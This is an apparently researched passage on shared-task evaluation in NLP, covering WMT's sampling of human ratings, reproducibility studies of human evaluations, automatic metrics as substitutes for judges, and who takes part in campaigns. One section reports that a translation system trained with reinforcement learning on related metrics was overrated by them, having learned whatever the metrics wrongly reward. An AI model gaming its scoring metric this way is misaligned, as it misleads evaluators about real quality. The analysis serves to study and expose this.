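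To test the method, they replayed 37 WMT campaigns from 2023 to 2025, with about 290,000 ratings, as if the organisers had collected only some of the ratings. They compared each resulting ranking with the one from the full data, using a correlation that gives more weight to mistakes near the top. Averaged over different budgets, the correlation was 0.924 for equal allocation and 0.951 for rank-based allocation. A more elaborate method, which assigns each new judgement where it should most reduce confusion between systems, scored 0.950.

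The gain comes with less certainty about the order of the lower-ranked systems. This may affect teams in the constrained track most, because they compete only with one another and often rank well below the large commercial models. A university group that wants to know whether its small model beat another small model needs accurate ratings in the middle of the table.

Zouhar and colleagues also warn that judges may change their standards during a campaign. Most of the later texts come from good systems, and judges who have grown used to them may start to mark harshly. If dynamic sampling were combined with contrastive ESA, good systems would appear more often and so share a screen with other good systems more often than weak ones do. They would therefore incur the half-point penalty for strong neighbours more often. The penalty is small, but in the English–Japanese trial the two leading systems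 were at most 0.8 points apart.

WMT used dynamic sampling in 2026, and the organisers called their findings paper *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the data they released, reports 561,481 marked errors across 23 campaigns and 48 systems. Only 19.2% of the paragraph–system combinations have more than one annotation, whereas in 2025 every paragraph judged with ESA had two. Spreading the judgements more thinly lets a campaign cover more texts and systems, but it leaves fewer repeated ratings for measuring how far the judges agree.

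## Whether human evaluations can be repeated

Even if the judges in one campaign agree with one another, a new group of judges might produce a different result. WMT's English–Japanese reference, for example, came first in the official ranking but third or fifth in a later experiment. Researchers in language generation have studied the question with an unusual kind of shared task. Each team reruns a published human evaluation instead of building a system, and the organisers measure how far the new results agree with the old ones.

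### A shared task without winners

The idea came from Belz, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *ReproGen*. They cited a survey of about 170 papers from 20 years of language generation, in which a third of the human evaluations had fewer than ten evaluators and 22% had four or fewer. The papers often didn't make clear how many people had taken part, or even which language the system wrote. Belz and colleagues knew of only one published attempt in the field to repeat another group's human evaluation. It confirmed the ranking of some text simplification systems, though with lower average scores.

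ReproGen ran in 2021 and 2022, without a leaderboard. In one track, teams repeated an evaluation from a short list of papers whose authors had agreed to help, and in the other they repeated one of their own. For human evaluations, they normally reused the original systems' texts and repeated only the evaluation. They also filled in the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a form that records details such as the number of judges, the question and the rating scale. *The ReproGen Shared Task on Reproducibility of Human Evaluations in NLG* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) reports that nine teams registered in 2021 but only four submitted. The other five gave the cost and the amount of work as their main reasons for dropping out.

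In 2023 the organisers renamed the series ReproNLP and extended it to all of language technology (ReproNLP, 2023). Most repeats now came from ReproHum, a UK-funded project with partner labs in many countries. The project planned for two labs to repeat each experiment separately. To save money, each lab repeated the rating of only one quality, such as fluency, on one data set. The labs got their materials from the project team and did not contact the original authors or each other. By 2025 all the participants were ReproHum partners, and the organisers expected that edition to be the last.

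### Measuring agreement between two experiments

One experiment in the series tested a program that writes questions and answers about children's stories. Evaluators rated the readability of each question–answer pair from 1 to 5. The original study compared the program with a baseline and with pairs written by people. A team from Bucharest repeated the experiment in 2024, and a lab at Twente repeated it for the 2025 edition.

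| Source of the questions | Original | Bucharest, 2024 | Twente, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.95 | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| New program | 4.71 | 4.52 | 3.85 |
| Baseline | 4.08 | 4.17 | 3.14 |

To compare individual scores, the organisers use CV\*, a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples. An ordinary coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. With only two or three scores it tends to be too low, so CV\* corrects it upwards. The following formula gives the published values:

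$$\text{CV}^* = 100\left(1+\frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{s/c_4}{\bar{x}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of scores, $\bar{x}$ their mean and $s$ their standard deviation. The constant $c_4$ is 0.798 for two scores and 0.886 for three. For the new program in the original and the Twente study, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Shift the scale so that it starts at 0, which turns 4.71 and 3.85 into 3.71 and 2.85. Their mean is 3.28.
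2. Calculate the standard deviation, 0.608, and divide it by 0.798, which gives 0.762.
3. Divide by the mean, which gives 0.232.
4. Multiply by 1.125 and by 100, which gives a CV\* of 26.1.

With two scores, CV\* is almost exactly their difference as a percentage of their mean. The Bucharest score for the same program gives a CV\* of 5.2. The organisers call values up to about 10 good, from there to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor.

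They also calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores, and the share of system pairs ranked in the same order. The two repeats did equally well on these measures, with both keeping all three pairs in order and correlating with the original at 0.99, although Twente's evaluators were much harsher.

CV\* depends on which end of the scale counts as zero, and this weakness affects some of the worst results in the series. In one experiment, evaluators ranked two summarisers, with 1 for the better and 2 for the worse. One summariser's average ranks in three runs were 1.38, 1.27 and 1.49, which gives a CV\* of 35. If 2 had meant better, the same judgements would have given 22, which is medium rather than poor. Small counts are a bigger problem. If the original study found no repetitions in a system's output and the new one found some, CV\* is 199.4 whether the new count is 9 or 13.

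### Results from 2021 to 2025

| Edition | What teams repeated | Average CV\* per study or criterion, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| ReproGen 2021 | Four human evaluations | 12–72 |
| ReproGen 2022 | Four human evaluations and one set of automatic scores | 9–68 for the human evaluations |
| ReproNLP 2023 | Ratings of 11 qualities | 3–85 |
| ReproNLP 2024 | Nine evaluations by partner labs, five of them twice, and three studies by other teams | 3–150 for the partner labs |
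| ReproNLP 2025 | Six evaluations, two of them twice | 1–59 |

The worst result of 2021 came from repeating a study of whether readers prefer hedged or blunt messages about progress towards a degree. The original study had 25 postgraduates as evaluators, and the repeat had only 11 people, all colleagues of the researcher at a travel company. The new group may not have known some of the terms, and had less reason to care.

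*The 2022 ReproGen Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLG* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2022) reports averages below 12 for studies in which people rated or ranked texts, and above 34 for those in which they labelled errors. Automatic scores were much easier to repeat. One team got exactly the published scores by running the original scripts on the original outputs, and came within about 3% after generating the outputs again.

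*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) pooled the results from 2023 to 2025 to find which conditions went with better agreement. Studies with more evaluators agreed better, and CV\* was below 23 in 13 of the 14 cases with at least seven evaluators. Agreement was also good on scales with few options. Seven of the nine ratings with a CV\* under 11 offered three choices or fewer. Comparing systems with one another gave an average CV\* of 16, against 23 for rating each text separately. Agreement was worst on difficult judgements, and the two highest CV\* values both came from studies in which people counted things in the texts.

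These patterns are suggestive, but the studies differed in many ways at once. The two best results of 2025 combined comparison, a choice between two or three options and a relatively large number of evaluators, so it is impossible to tell which of these helped. However, three evaluators were enough in one 2023 study, whose three ratings had values of 3, 7 and 10. CV\* works poorly with small counts, which probably explains part of the trouble with counting.

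When two labs repeat the same experiment and get different results, the design cannot explain the difference. In one such case, three evaluators ranked explanations of fact-checking verdicts by how well they covered the important points. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) confirmed all three of the original pairwise rankings, while a lab at Peking University confirmed one and found that the original's top system came last.

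For 2025 the organisers tried to settle such conflicts by giving the evaluators' instructions to language models. In one original study, two people had agreed that 16%, 33% and 67% of the scientific definitions from three systems contained errors. The figures were 57%, 51% and 54% in the repeat, and 25%, 35% and 85% with the models. Belz and colleagues concluded that the original was more likely to be right. This is a reasonable guess, but the models may have agreed with the original evaluators because they share a bias. Having experts check the definitions would be a better test.

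### Missing information and faulty originals

The shared tasks ran into three obstacles that a 2023 paper by ReproHum's partners names in its title: "Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws". Belz and Thomson (2024) cite the paper in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*.

Teams often could not find out what the original researchers had done. One team in 2022 could not learn who the evaluators were, which texts each had rated, or whether they had been able to ask questions about the guidelines. Another found that the original evaluators had never written down their instructions for labelling errors. In 2025 a lab had to recover scores from a published bar chart by counting pixels.

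Authors who had promised to help did not always do so. After teams complained of this in 2022, the organisers collected the materials themselves before offering a study. Some researchers did cooperate. In *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), two of the original researchers helped repeat an evaluation of a program that detects translation errors. But researchers take a risk when they agree to help. One author whose results another team had failed to match feared that readers would suspect misconduct, and Belz and colleagues left the study out of a survey.

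Some of the original evaluations also contained mistakes. Both labs recalculated the fact-checking experiment's published averages from the raw responses, and their results differed from the published figures and from each other. The story-question evaluators were asked to rate "readability", but the instructions defined it as grammatical and clear language, which combines at least two criteria.

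At first, ReproHum tried to resolve every unclear detail to make the repeat as close as possible to the original. The team decided this was infeasible and stopped after 2023. Instead, when something was missing, the labs drafted a solution and the project team approved one version for both labs. Belz and Thomson defend the change, arguing that an evaluation should be robust to minor differences anyway. This seems right, because a result that holds only with one lab's web form is of little use to anyone choosing a system.

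The published figures probably overstate how repeatable human evaluations are, because the organisers could include only studies whose authors agreed and supplied enough information. These studies are likely to be more careful than average. Poor reporting is only one reason evaluations are hard to repeat. The overview *Natural Language Generation* (2025) adds that the quality of a text is inherently difficult to quantify, and questions whether an objective quality exists at all.

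### Do rankings survive when scores do not?

One reply to these results is that the scores don't need to match, because evaluators may be harsher in one place than another, as at Twente, and still prefer the same systems. Belz and Thomson similarly write that in many contexts researchers care most about pairwise rankings.

ReproHum's partner labs carried out 22 repeats of human evaluations in 2024 and 2025, and the reports for those years give the order of every pair of systems in the original and in the repeat. Of the 154 pairs, 116 (75%) kept their order. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about half.

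| Average CV\* between original and repeat | Repeats | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 7 | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| 10 to 30 | 7 | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Over 30 | 8 | 49 of 71 (69%) |

When the scores matched closely, the rankings nearly always did too. When they did not, 68 of 103 pairs of systems kept their order, which is better than chance but far from reliable. Rankings therefore hold up despite different scores in some experiments but not in others. A lab at Groningen repeated a study of how fluently three systems define scientific terms, and it gave every system a much lower score than the original study did but ranked them in the same order. When a study on rewriting sentences was repeated at Charles University, six of 15 pairs kept their order and the best system in the original study came last.

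The percentages are rough because pairs from the same experiment are not independent, and one experiment on summaries of meetings supplies 42 of the 71 pairs in the bottom row. That experiment also shows that pairs can change places even when their original scores were not close. The reference summaries originally scored 4.70 on a five-point scale, more than a point ahead of the next best. When two labs repeated the experiment, one gave them 4.60 and the other gave them 2.40, which put them third of seven.

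Readers of a shared task may care only about which system won. Of the 22 evaluations that were repeated, 19 originally had a clear leader. The same system led again in 14 of the repeats, and a different system led in the other five.

### One evaluation per campaign

Most shared tasks have people evaluate the systems only once. Their significance tests do not make up for this. WMT's Wilcoxon test, for example, uses the scores of only one set of judges, so a small p-value is weak evidence that another set would agree.

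Changing the texts in a human evaluation can affect the results as much as changing the judges. Thomson and Reiter ran a shared task on finding factual errors in generated text, and in 2022 they repeated its human annotation. The same annotators labelled errors in the output of the same three systems, but in a different sample of texts. According to that year's report, the number of errors of each type changed by 60% on average in one repeat and by 77% in the other. The samples had only 10 to 13 texts per system. But the error types that were common in the original were mostly common in the repeats, with correlations of about 0.9.

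There is less direct evidence on large campaigns. ReproGen offered teams the human evaluation from the E2E challenge in both years, but no team that submitted chose it. The study of meeting summaries had four evaluators and ten texts per system. WMT collects far more scores per system, so its averages should be more stable, although extra scores would not remove the effect of any preference that all its judges share.

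Organisers could check this cheaply by having a second, separately recruited group judge part of the test set. If a second reader in the river-gauge task put Alder ahead of Birch but the template last again, the organisers could report with some confidence that the template was the least readable, and leave first place undecided. They would also need to keep the instructions, the rating form and the individual judgements, because other labs could not repeat the evaluation without them.

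## Automatic scores as a substitute for people

Automatic scores are easier to repeat than human ratings and take far less work to obtain. For English–Italian in 2025, WMT's judges made 7,740 annotations at about 100 seconds each, more than 210 hours of work on one language pair. Replacing judges with automatic scores is worthwhile only if the scores lead to the same conclusions as the judges' ratings would.

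### Counting shared words

BLEU measures how many of an output's word sequences, from one to four words long, also occur in a reference text. If $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences that match, $c$ the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The first factor lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference, because a system could otherwise score well by producing only the few words most likely to match the reference.

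Suppose the hydrologist's notice reads "The river will rise slowly tonight and peak at noon", and a system writes the same sentence with "midnight" instead of "noon". Nine of its ten words match, as do eight of nine pairs, seven of eight triples and six of seven four-word sequences. The product of these shares is 0.6, and the score is its fourth root, 0.88, which is very high for a notice that gets the time of the peak wrong by twelve hours. Another system writes "Water levels will climb gradually overnight, reaching their highest point at noon". This is correct, but it scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Researchers usually add up the matches over a whole test set, which avoids most zeros, but a system still loses points for wording that differs from the reference.

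The problem may be worse in generation than in translation. In *Why doesnt BLEU work for NLG?*, Reiter speculates that one reason is that generated texts may already be better than the human references. Another is that readers like variety, while BLEU gives higher scores to systems that repeat the most common wording.

Later metrics match text less strictly. chrF compares sequences of characters, so a wrong word ending lowers the score less. BERTScore and YiSi-1 represent each word in context as a list of numbers from a language model, so "rise" and "climb" count as a close match.

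### Learned metrics and model judges

Researchers build a learned metric by training a language model to predict the scores that people gave to earlier outputs. COMET-22 predicts a rating from the source, the translation and the reference. Its training data are mainly ratings that WMT's judges gave from 2017 to 2019. CometKiwi predicts a rating without a reference, so it can be used on any new text. Shared tasks therefore supply both training data and test data for learned metrics.

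The newest approach is to give a general-purpose language model the instructions a human judge would get. GEMBA-ESA, for example, uses a model to carry out Error Span Annotation. The model needs no training on ratings, but its results depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) found that the same model's agreement with experts on the location of errors varied from 27.0 to 39.3 out of 100 depending on the prompt.

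### Testing a metric against judges

Testing a metric requires many systems that people have rated, and shared tasks supply them, as Reiter and Belz had hoped. WMT reuses the ratings from its translation task in a separate task for evaluation programs. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compares 48 programs on the translations of around 20 systems per language pair. The 48 include older metrics and general-purpose models that the organisers ran themselves.

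They measured agreement with the judges in two ways. At the system level, they averaged each program's scores for every translation system and checked whether the averages ranked the systems in the same order as the judges did. At the segment level, they took two translations of the same paragraph and checked whether the program gave the higher score to the one the judge had rated higher. A program can do well on one and badly on the other, because random mistakes cancel out over hundreds of paragraphs but mistakes that always benefit the same system do not. An organiser ranking systems needs system-level agreement, while a publisher deciding which paragraphs to send to a human reviser needs segment-level agreement.

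Earlier campaigns often reported Pearson's correlation for this purpose, but a single terrible system can inflate it. Lavie and colleagues instead used measures based on the share of pairs on which the program and the judges agree, averaged here over the 14 language pairs with references:

| Program | Type | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Model judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
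| TASER-Ref | Model judge with step-by-step reasoning | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Model judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Word similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Learned | 0.709 | 0.539 |

Guessing would score about 0.5 at the system level, but less at the segment level, because judges sometimes give two translations the same score. A control program that looked only at the source text, and so gave every translation of it the same score, was right 19% of the time. Those cases must be the ties, so guessing the winner of each pair would score about 0.40. Even the best program did not score far above that.

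The organisers were surprised that the old metrics did so well, and suggest that the difficult texts, long paragraphs and wider range of languages may have contributed. The quality of the judges' ratings may also matter, since most of the analysis uses one rating per translation and the judges often disagreed. The same year's translation task illustrates a more specific reason for COMET's poor result at the system level.

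### First by metric, lower by people

WMT combined five scores into a ranking, AutoRank, to choose which systems people would judge. Two scores came from GEMBA-ESA, with GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A as judges, and three came from the learned metrics MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers used only a version of chrF because nobody had established that the five scores were reliable for those languages.

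Shy-hunyuan-MT, the leading constrained system, came first in AutoRank for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. In the human evaluation it reached the winning cluster in three of 16 pairs. Kocmi and colleagues give these results, in which the ranks include the human reference where there was one:

| English into | Shy's rank by AutoRank | Shy's rank by people | Shy's human score | Best machine score |
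|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Shy was a good system, but the metrics overrated it, slightly in some languages and enormously in others. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that its training is the cause. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces translations and is trained to make the highly scored ones more likely. The scores came from XCOMET and from GEMBA with DeepSeek V3 as the judge, both close relatives of metrics in AutoRank. This training improves translations where the metric is right, but it also teaches the model to produce whatever the metric wrongly rewards.

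Other teams used similar metrics after training to choose among candidate translations, which is called reranking. Eleven teams reported using a form of it called minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate that a metric rates as most similar to the others. Reranking can inflate a system's score even if its translations do not improve. Suppose a system produces eight equally good versions of a paragraph, and the metric's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. The version with the highest score will on average be overrated by about 7 points. If the organisers use the same metric, the system's score will include all of that error. A related metric would include part of it, and an unrelated one none.

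The organisers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank. They combined several metrics partly to limit this bias, but the learned metrics tend to make the same mistakes. For Egyptian Arabic, for example, both model judges rated GPT-4.1's translations above Shy's, as people did, though one of those judges was GPT-4.1 itself. All three learned metrics put Shy well ahead, and they outweighed the judges in the combined score. Most of Shy's Arabic was presumably in the standard variety rather than the Egyptian one, a fault that the learned metrics cannot reliably detect.

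Metric-based training cannot explain all overrating by automatic scores. Shy also led AutoRank for Maasai, where chrF was the only metric, but people ranked it sixth. Reranking candidates with metrics does not always lead to overrating either. Algharb did this and came about fourth in AutoRank for English–Chinese, but people ranked it first. Choosing well among candidates does improve translations, and Wu and colleagues reported in 2026 that having a model compare candidates with one another matched human judgement much better than the usual metric-based selection.

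Lavie and colleagues tested the explanation by repeating their analysis without the translation systems that might have used metrics in this way, which left mainly general-purpose models and public translation services. COMET-22's system-level agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's and GPT-4.1's hardly changed. This is good evidence that tuning had distorted the learned metrics, because BLEU should also have improved if the remaining systems were simply easier to evaluate. A team that has used a metric anywhere in training therefore needs a different one to measure its progress.

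The distortion affects official results too. Systems that AutoRank left out of the human evaluation kept their automatic rank as their final one.

### Finding the errors themselves

In some shared tasks, teams identify the errors in a text instead of scoring it. In Thomson and Reiter's 2021 task on factual errors, the texts were summaries of basketball games that neural systems had written from tables of statistics. Human annotators had marked the errors and sorted them into types such as wrong numbers, names and words. Teams developed their methods on 60 annotated summaries and were tested on 30 more. They could submit either a program or a procedure for human annotators.

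The best program, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, found about 69% of the errors, and roughly three quarters of the errors it flagged were real. An entry from Laval University in Quebec, in which a person corrected a program's annotations, found about 84%, and nearly nine in ten of the errors it flagged were real. Programs could check a player's points against the table, but they struggled with claims that required calculation or inference, such as whether a team had dominated the second half.

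WMT's 2025 evaluation task included a similar test for translation. Lavie and colleagues compared the characters each program marked as errors with those a judge had marked, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The best program averaged 13.5, and a second human judge 47.5. The human average is raised considerably by languages where judges marked whole paragraphs as wrong, such as Maasai, at 93, and Egyptian Arabic, at 78. For English–Japanese, the second judge scored only 12.0 and the best program 10.1, so one can conclude little about either from that language pair. In another part of the task, teams corrected translations, but the organisers ranked the corrections with a version of COMET, which carries the same risk as AutoRank.

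A year later, programs were doing much better on at least one language pair. Popov and colleagues had three professional linguists annotate 600 English–Russian translations, and measured how well any method matched them:

| Annotator | Match on error locations | Correct choice between two translations |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 45.5 | 75.3% |
| ORBIT, combining three language models | 52.1 | 69.3% |
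| GEMBA-ESA | 31.0 | 57.3% |
| WMT's own judges | 20.6 | 42.7% |

ORBIT cost about a twentieth as much as the experts. It found errors as well as they did but was still worse at deciding which translation was better overall. These results may slightly overstate its performance, because Popov and colleagues chose among designs by testing them on the same 600 translations, although the main design principles also held for five other language pairs. The low figures for WMT's judges suggest that some apparent errors of automatic metrics in shared tasks are errors in the human ratings.

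WMT (2026) kept the error-marking and scoring tasks and added one in which programs pick out paragraphs that contain no errors and can be published without review. The new task covered 21 language pairs. The organisers dropped English–Korean because they could not obtain human evaluations to test the programs against. Machine Translate lists the findings paper under the title "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". If small models are good enough, metrics will cost even less to run. *Pterodactyl* (Garland, 2026) describes an entry built for the scoring and error-free tasks with fast, inexpensive models. Open models also make it easier to repeat evaluations that use models as judges, since researchers can keep a copy, whereas a company can change or withdraw an online model.

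### Where metrics save work

Metrics are most useful where the alternative is no evaluation at all. A team that wants to compare fifty versions of its own system cannot hire judges each time. Even so, small gains in a metric are weak evidence of better output. Lavie and colleagues calculated that a difference of about 0.9 BLEU points out of 100 is usually statistically significant when measured by BLEU alone, but that it takes a difference of about 3 points to be 80% confident that judges would also find a significant difference between the two systems.

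The choice of metric depends partly on the quality of the human references. The system-level agreement of BLEU and similar metrics was about 0.15 lower with poor references than with good ones, while the agreement of GPT-4.1, which did not use the references, differed by only 0.03. The 2025 results support using a strong model judge that none of the entrants trained on to separate systems of clearly different quality in widely used languages, but not to rank the top few.

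Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, propose using metrics to reduce the number of human ratings instead of replacing them altogether. In the simplest form of the method, people might rate two systems on 100 texts, for example, while a metric scores both systems on the same texts and 900 others.

1. On the 900 texts, the metric puts system A ahead of system B by 6 points.
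2. On the 100 texts, it puts A ahead by 5 points, but people put A ahead by only 2. The metric therefore overrates A's lead by 3 points.
3. Subtracting this from 6 gives an estimated lead of 3 points.

The estimate is unbiased even if the metric is not, as long as the 100 texts are a random sample. When there are many unrated texts, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric's score differences and people's. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the ratings, and a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%. Gao and colleagues tested the approach on six WMT datasets and found it more efficient than human ratings alone. The approach would also remove most of the advantage of training on the metric, because the inflated scores would show up in the texts that people had rated.

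## Who takes part and what the numbers reveal

A shared task can rank only the systems entered in it. Overview papers usually report how many took part, but the figure may count registrations, teams, systems or system papers. Within a single campaign, the largest of these counts can be almost ten times the smallest.

### From registration to system paper

In a recent SemEval task, systems estimated how positive and how excited the writer of a review or social-media post was about each thing mentioned. In *SemEval-2026 Task 3*, Yu, Becker and colleagues (2026) report more than 400 participants, who made 3,021 submissions in the development phase and 244 in the evaluation phase. The published results cover 112 submissions from 42 teams.

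The 400 probably counts individual people, so part of the fall to 42 teams only reflects people working together. Submissions fell from 244 to 112 for two reasons, which the published figures do not separate. Participants could submit up to four runs, and only the last one counted, so some of the missing submissions are earlier attempts. The organisers also left out every team that did not write a paper. It is unclear how many teams this removed, because Yu and colleagues attribute the 112 submissions to 44 teams in one place and 42 in another.

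Jiang, Ilievski and Ma (2024) report in *SemEval-2024 Task 9* that a contest on multiple-choice brainteasers drew 483 submissions from 182 participants. Of these, 398 came from the practice phase, when teams could submit as often as they liked. The other 85 were final entries, 48 for puzzles about a situation and 37 for puzzles about words. Only 28 teams wrote a paper.

In 2025, 43 teams registered for the WMT translation task, and seven withdrew or were disqualified. The remaining 36 made 96 submissions, and each team chose one as its primary system. Kocmi and colleagues list no paper and no information about the approach for three of these teams.

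| | SemEval-2024 Task 9 | SemEval-2026 Task 3 | WMT translation 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed up | 182 participants | over 400 participants | 43 teams |
| Submissions on test data | up to three per team | 244 | 96 |
| Entries in the results | 85 | 112 | 36 |
| System papers | 28 | 42 | 33 at most |

The steepest falls from registration to submission are in the two SemEval tasks, where signing up took little effort. To discourage casual registration, some organisers treat it as a promise to submit a paper, and may ban a team that takes the data and drops out. Registration counts from such tasks are a better guide to how many teams intend to take part than counts from tasks that anyone can join with a click.

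### Teams that leave no paper

At least 20 of the 48 teams in the final ranking for situation puzzles (over 40%) wrote no paper, compared with the 9% that Nissim and colleagues found in their sample from 2014 to 2016. The teams without papers include some of the best. The teams behind Theo and gerald, the two entries that tied for first place on the word puzzles, wrote no paper, and neither did four others in the top ten. On the situation puzzles, five of the top ten wrote none.

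Jiang and colleagues kept these teams in the ranking. If they had dropped them, as the 2026 rule requires, two other teams would have shared first place on the word puzzles, and the winning score would have been 97.9% of answers correct instead of 99.0%. The situation puzzles would have had the same winner, but the team that finished eighth would have moved up to third.

Keeping teams without papers in the ranking does not recover the missing information about their methods. Jiang and colleagues based their conclusions about which methods worked on the 28 papers, so those conclusions do not cover the word-puzzle winners' methods. The 2026 rule ensures that readers can look up every ranked system, and it gives successful teams a reason to write a paper. However, the published winner is then only the best of the teams that wrote one, and readers cannot tell whether a better system was left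 out.

Weak results also go unreported in other ways. In the survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues, 70% of respondents said they tended to report positive rather than negative results. The paper also lists as a known problem that teams withdraw before the deadline for fear of a low rank. Suppose eight teams try the same method, four beat the baseline and write papers, and the other four fall short and withdraw. A reader of the papers would conclude that the method always beat the baseline, though it did so for only half the teams.

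The organisers of the E2E challenge on restaurant descriptions let teams in the lower half of the ranking withdraw their results or make them anonymous, so that weak results would be less embarrassing. When a team withdraws its results instead of making them anonymous, readers lose the evidence that its method failed.

### Who enters generation campaigns

Generation campaigns are mostly small, and they look larger when one counts systems instead of teams.

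| Campaign | Teams | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute selection pilot, 2007 | 6 | 22 |
| TUNA, 2008 | 8 | 33 |
| TUNA, 2009 | 4 | 6 |
| GIVE, first round | 4 | 5 |
| Surface Realisation, 2011 | 5 | 6 |
| E2E, 2017 | 17 institutions | 62 |

E2E had ten times as many systems as the 2011 Surface Realisation task, but only about three times as many teams. Its teams submitted between three and four systems each on average, as did those in the 2007 pilot. A team's systems are often variants of one another, so E2E's 62 systems amount to far fewer than 62 independent attempts at the problem.

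The 2024 round of GEM, a shared task on multilingual data-to-text generation and summarisation, produced eight system papers, according to *Proceedings of the Generation Challenges* (2024). Seven were on data-to-text generation. Three of those came from Dublin City University, and others from teams named after the universities of Turin, Saarland and Ohio State. No team was named after a company. Belz, who announced the Generation Challenges in 2008, was an author of two of the papers, and White, an organiser of the 2011 Surface Realisation task, was an author of Ohio State's. Evidently, only a small number of people keep this series going.

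In such a small community, organisers often enter their own tasks. Simon Mille is listed first on both the GEM overview and one of the Dublin papers. The Long Story Generation Challenge of the same year has two system papers in the proceedings, one written solely by Daria Seredina, who was also an organiser of the challenge.

WMT is much larger and attracts companies. Cohere, Yandex, Systran and Samsung entered in 2025, alongside universities such as Amsterdam and Charles University in Prague. Kocmi and colleagues count 60 participants, but 24 of these were systems that no team had entered and whose translations the organisers collected: 20 general-purpose language models, three online translation services and one dedicated translation model. Five of the other 36 came from Charles University, so there were fewer than 36 separate groups.

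Organisers also often take part at WMT. Machine Translate lists 25 papers describing systems for the 2026 translation task, and eight of them have an author who also co-wrote the organisers' findings paper. This is not directly comparable with Nissim and colleagues' 5.8%, which is a percentage of tasks rather than papers. The findings paper also has 31 authors, some of whom probably helped with only one language and never had access to the rest of the test set. Even so, if one of these systems ranks near the top, readers should check which language it won and what its authors did for the campaign.

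### Why people enter and why they drop out

Parra Escartín and colleagues ran their survey online from April to June 2017 and analysed 167 responses. Sixty-five respondents had organised a shared task. Of the 138 who reported how many shared tasks they had entered, 80% had entered at least two and 34% at least five.

Many respondents described their motives in their comments, although the survey had no question about them. They valued belonging to a research community and the chance to learn a new area quickly, and some saw a shared task as a team-building exercise. Others simply wanted to win. Two thirds said they tended to tune their systems to the evaluation metric instead of to a real application, and several defended this as sensible in a competition. Respondents disagreed on whether success mattered for future funding.

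People who had withdrawn from a task cited the effort of getting started, poor documentation, data that was hard to obtain, more work than they had expected, and other commitments. Some had not finished their systems in time.

Most respondents (81%) agreed that well-resourced groups had an unfair advantage, and their comments mentioned computing power, staff, time and access to data. A few replied that fairness should not matter because a shared task is not a competition, which is close to Nissim and colleagues' view. This is a reasonable position for organisers, but it is hard to reconcile with the many participants who said they had entered to do well.

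The answers on transparency were less consistent. Most respondents thought that organisers had run their tasks clearly, but 66% leaned towards saying that organisers had not made clear whether annotators could also compete, although many of them commented that they were unsure. 60% leaned towards allowing organisers to enter. Opponents said that organisers knew too much about the data, while supporters replied that a ban would discourage people from organising tasks. The 2024 Generation Challenges illustrate the supporters' point, since a ban would have removed one of only two papers on long stories. Many on both sides wanted the terms stated openly.

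The survey is weak evidence on what keeps people away, because only nine respondents said they had never entered a task and only five said they had withdrawn from one. It also predates the language models that now let a team enter some tasks without training a model.

### What a high number of entries shows

The most detailed record of participation is for SemEval. In *What is SemEval evaluating?*, Wysocki, Florea and Freitas (2020) examined 96 tasks from 2012 to 2019, counting only teams that submitted results. The total rose from 62 teams in 2012 to 646 in 2019, when 542 teams (84%) entered one of the four sentiment analysis tasks. The number of teams in all other tasks fell from 132 in 2017 to 104 in 2019, while SemEval as a whole tripled in size.

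It would be easy to conclude that sentiment analysis was the most important problem at SemEval. That inference needs three premises:

1. Teams choose tasks mainly for their importance.
2. Entering costs about the same in every task.
3. Each team in the total represents a separate decision to enter.

Participation in a shared task does not always mean that researchers think its problem is important, because survey respondents also entered to learn, to meet people and to win. The organisers of the 2026 sentiment task provided a starter kit, beginners' resources and a writing tutorial for junior researchers. These are good ways to bring people into the field, but a student who enters for the training has not necessarily judged the problem important.

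Wysocki and colleagues' own data count against the second premise. Between 2012 and 2017, tasks with simple outputs, such as a label or a score, drew 13.9 teams on average, and tasks with complex outputs, such as a program or a graph of meaning, drew 8.3. In 2018 and 2019, the averages were 43.5 for simple outputs and 7 for complex ones. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that ready-made machine-learning libraries, which suit standard classification, may explain the change. This fits the timing, since the libraries would have made tasks with simple outputs easier to enter without helping much with the rest. Growing interest in sentiment analysis, which businesses also use, remains a possible explanation.

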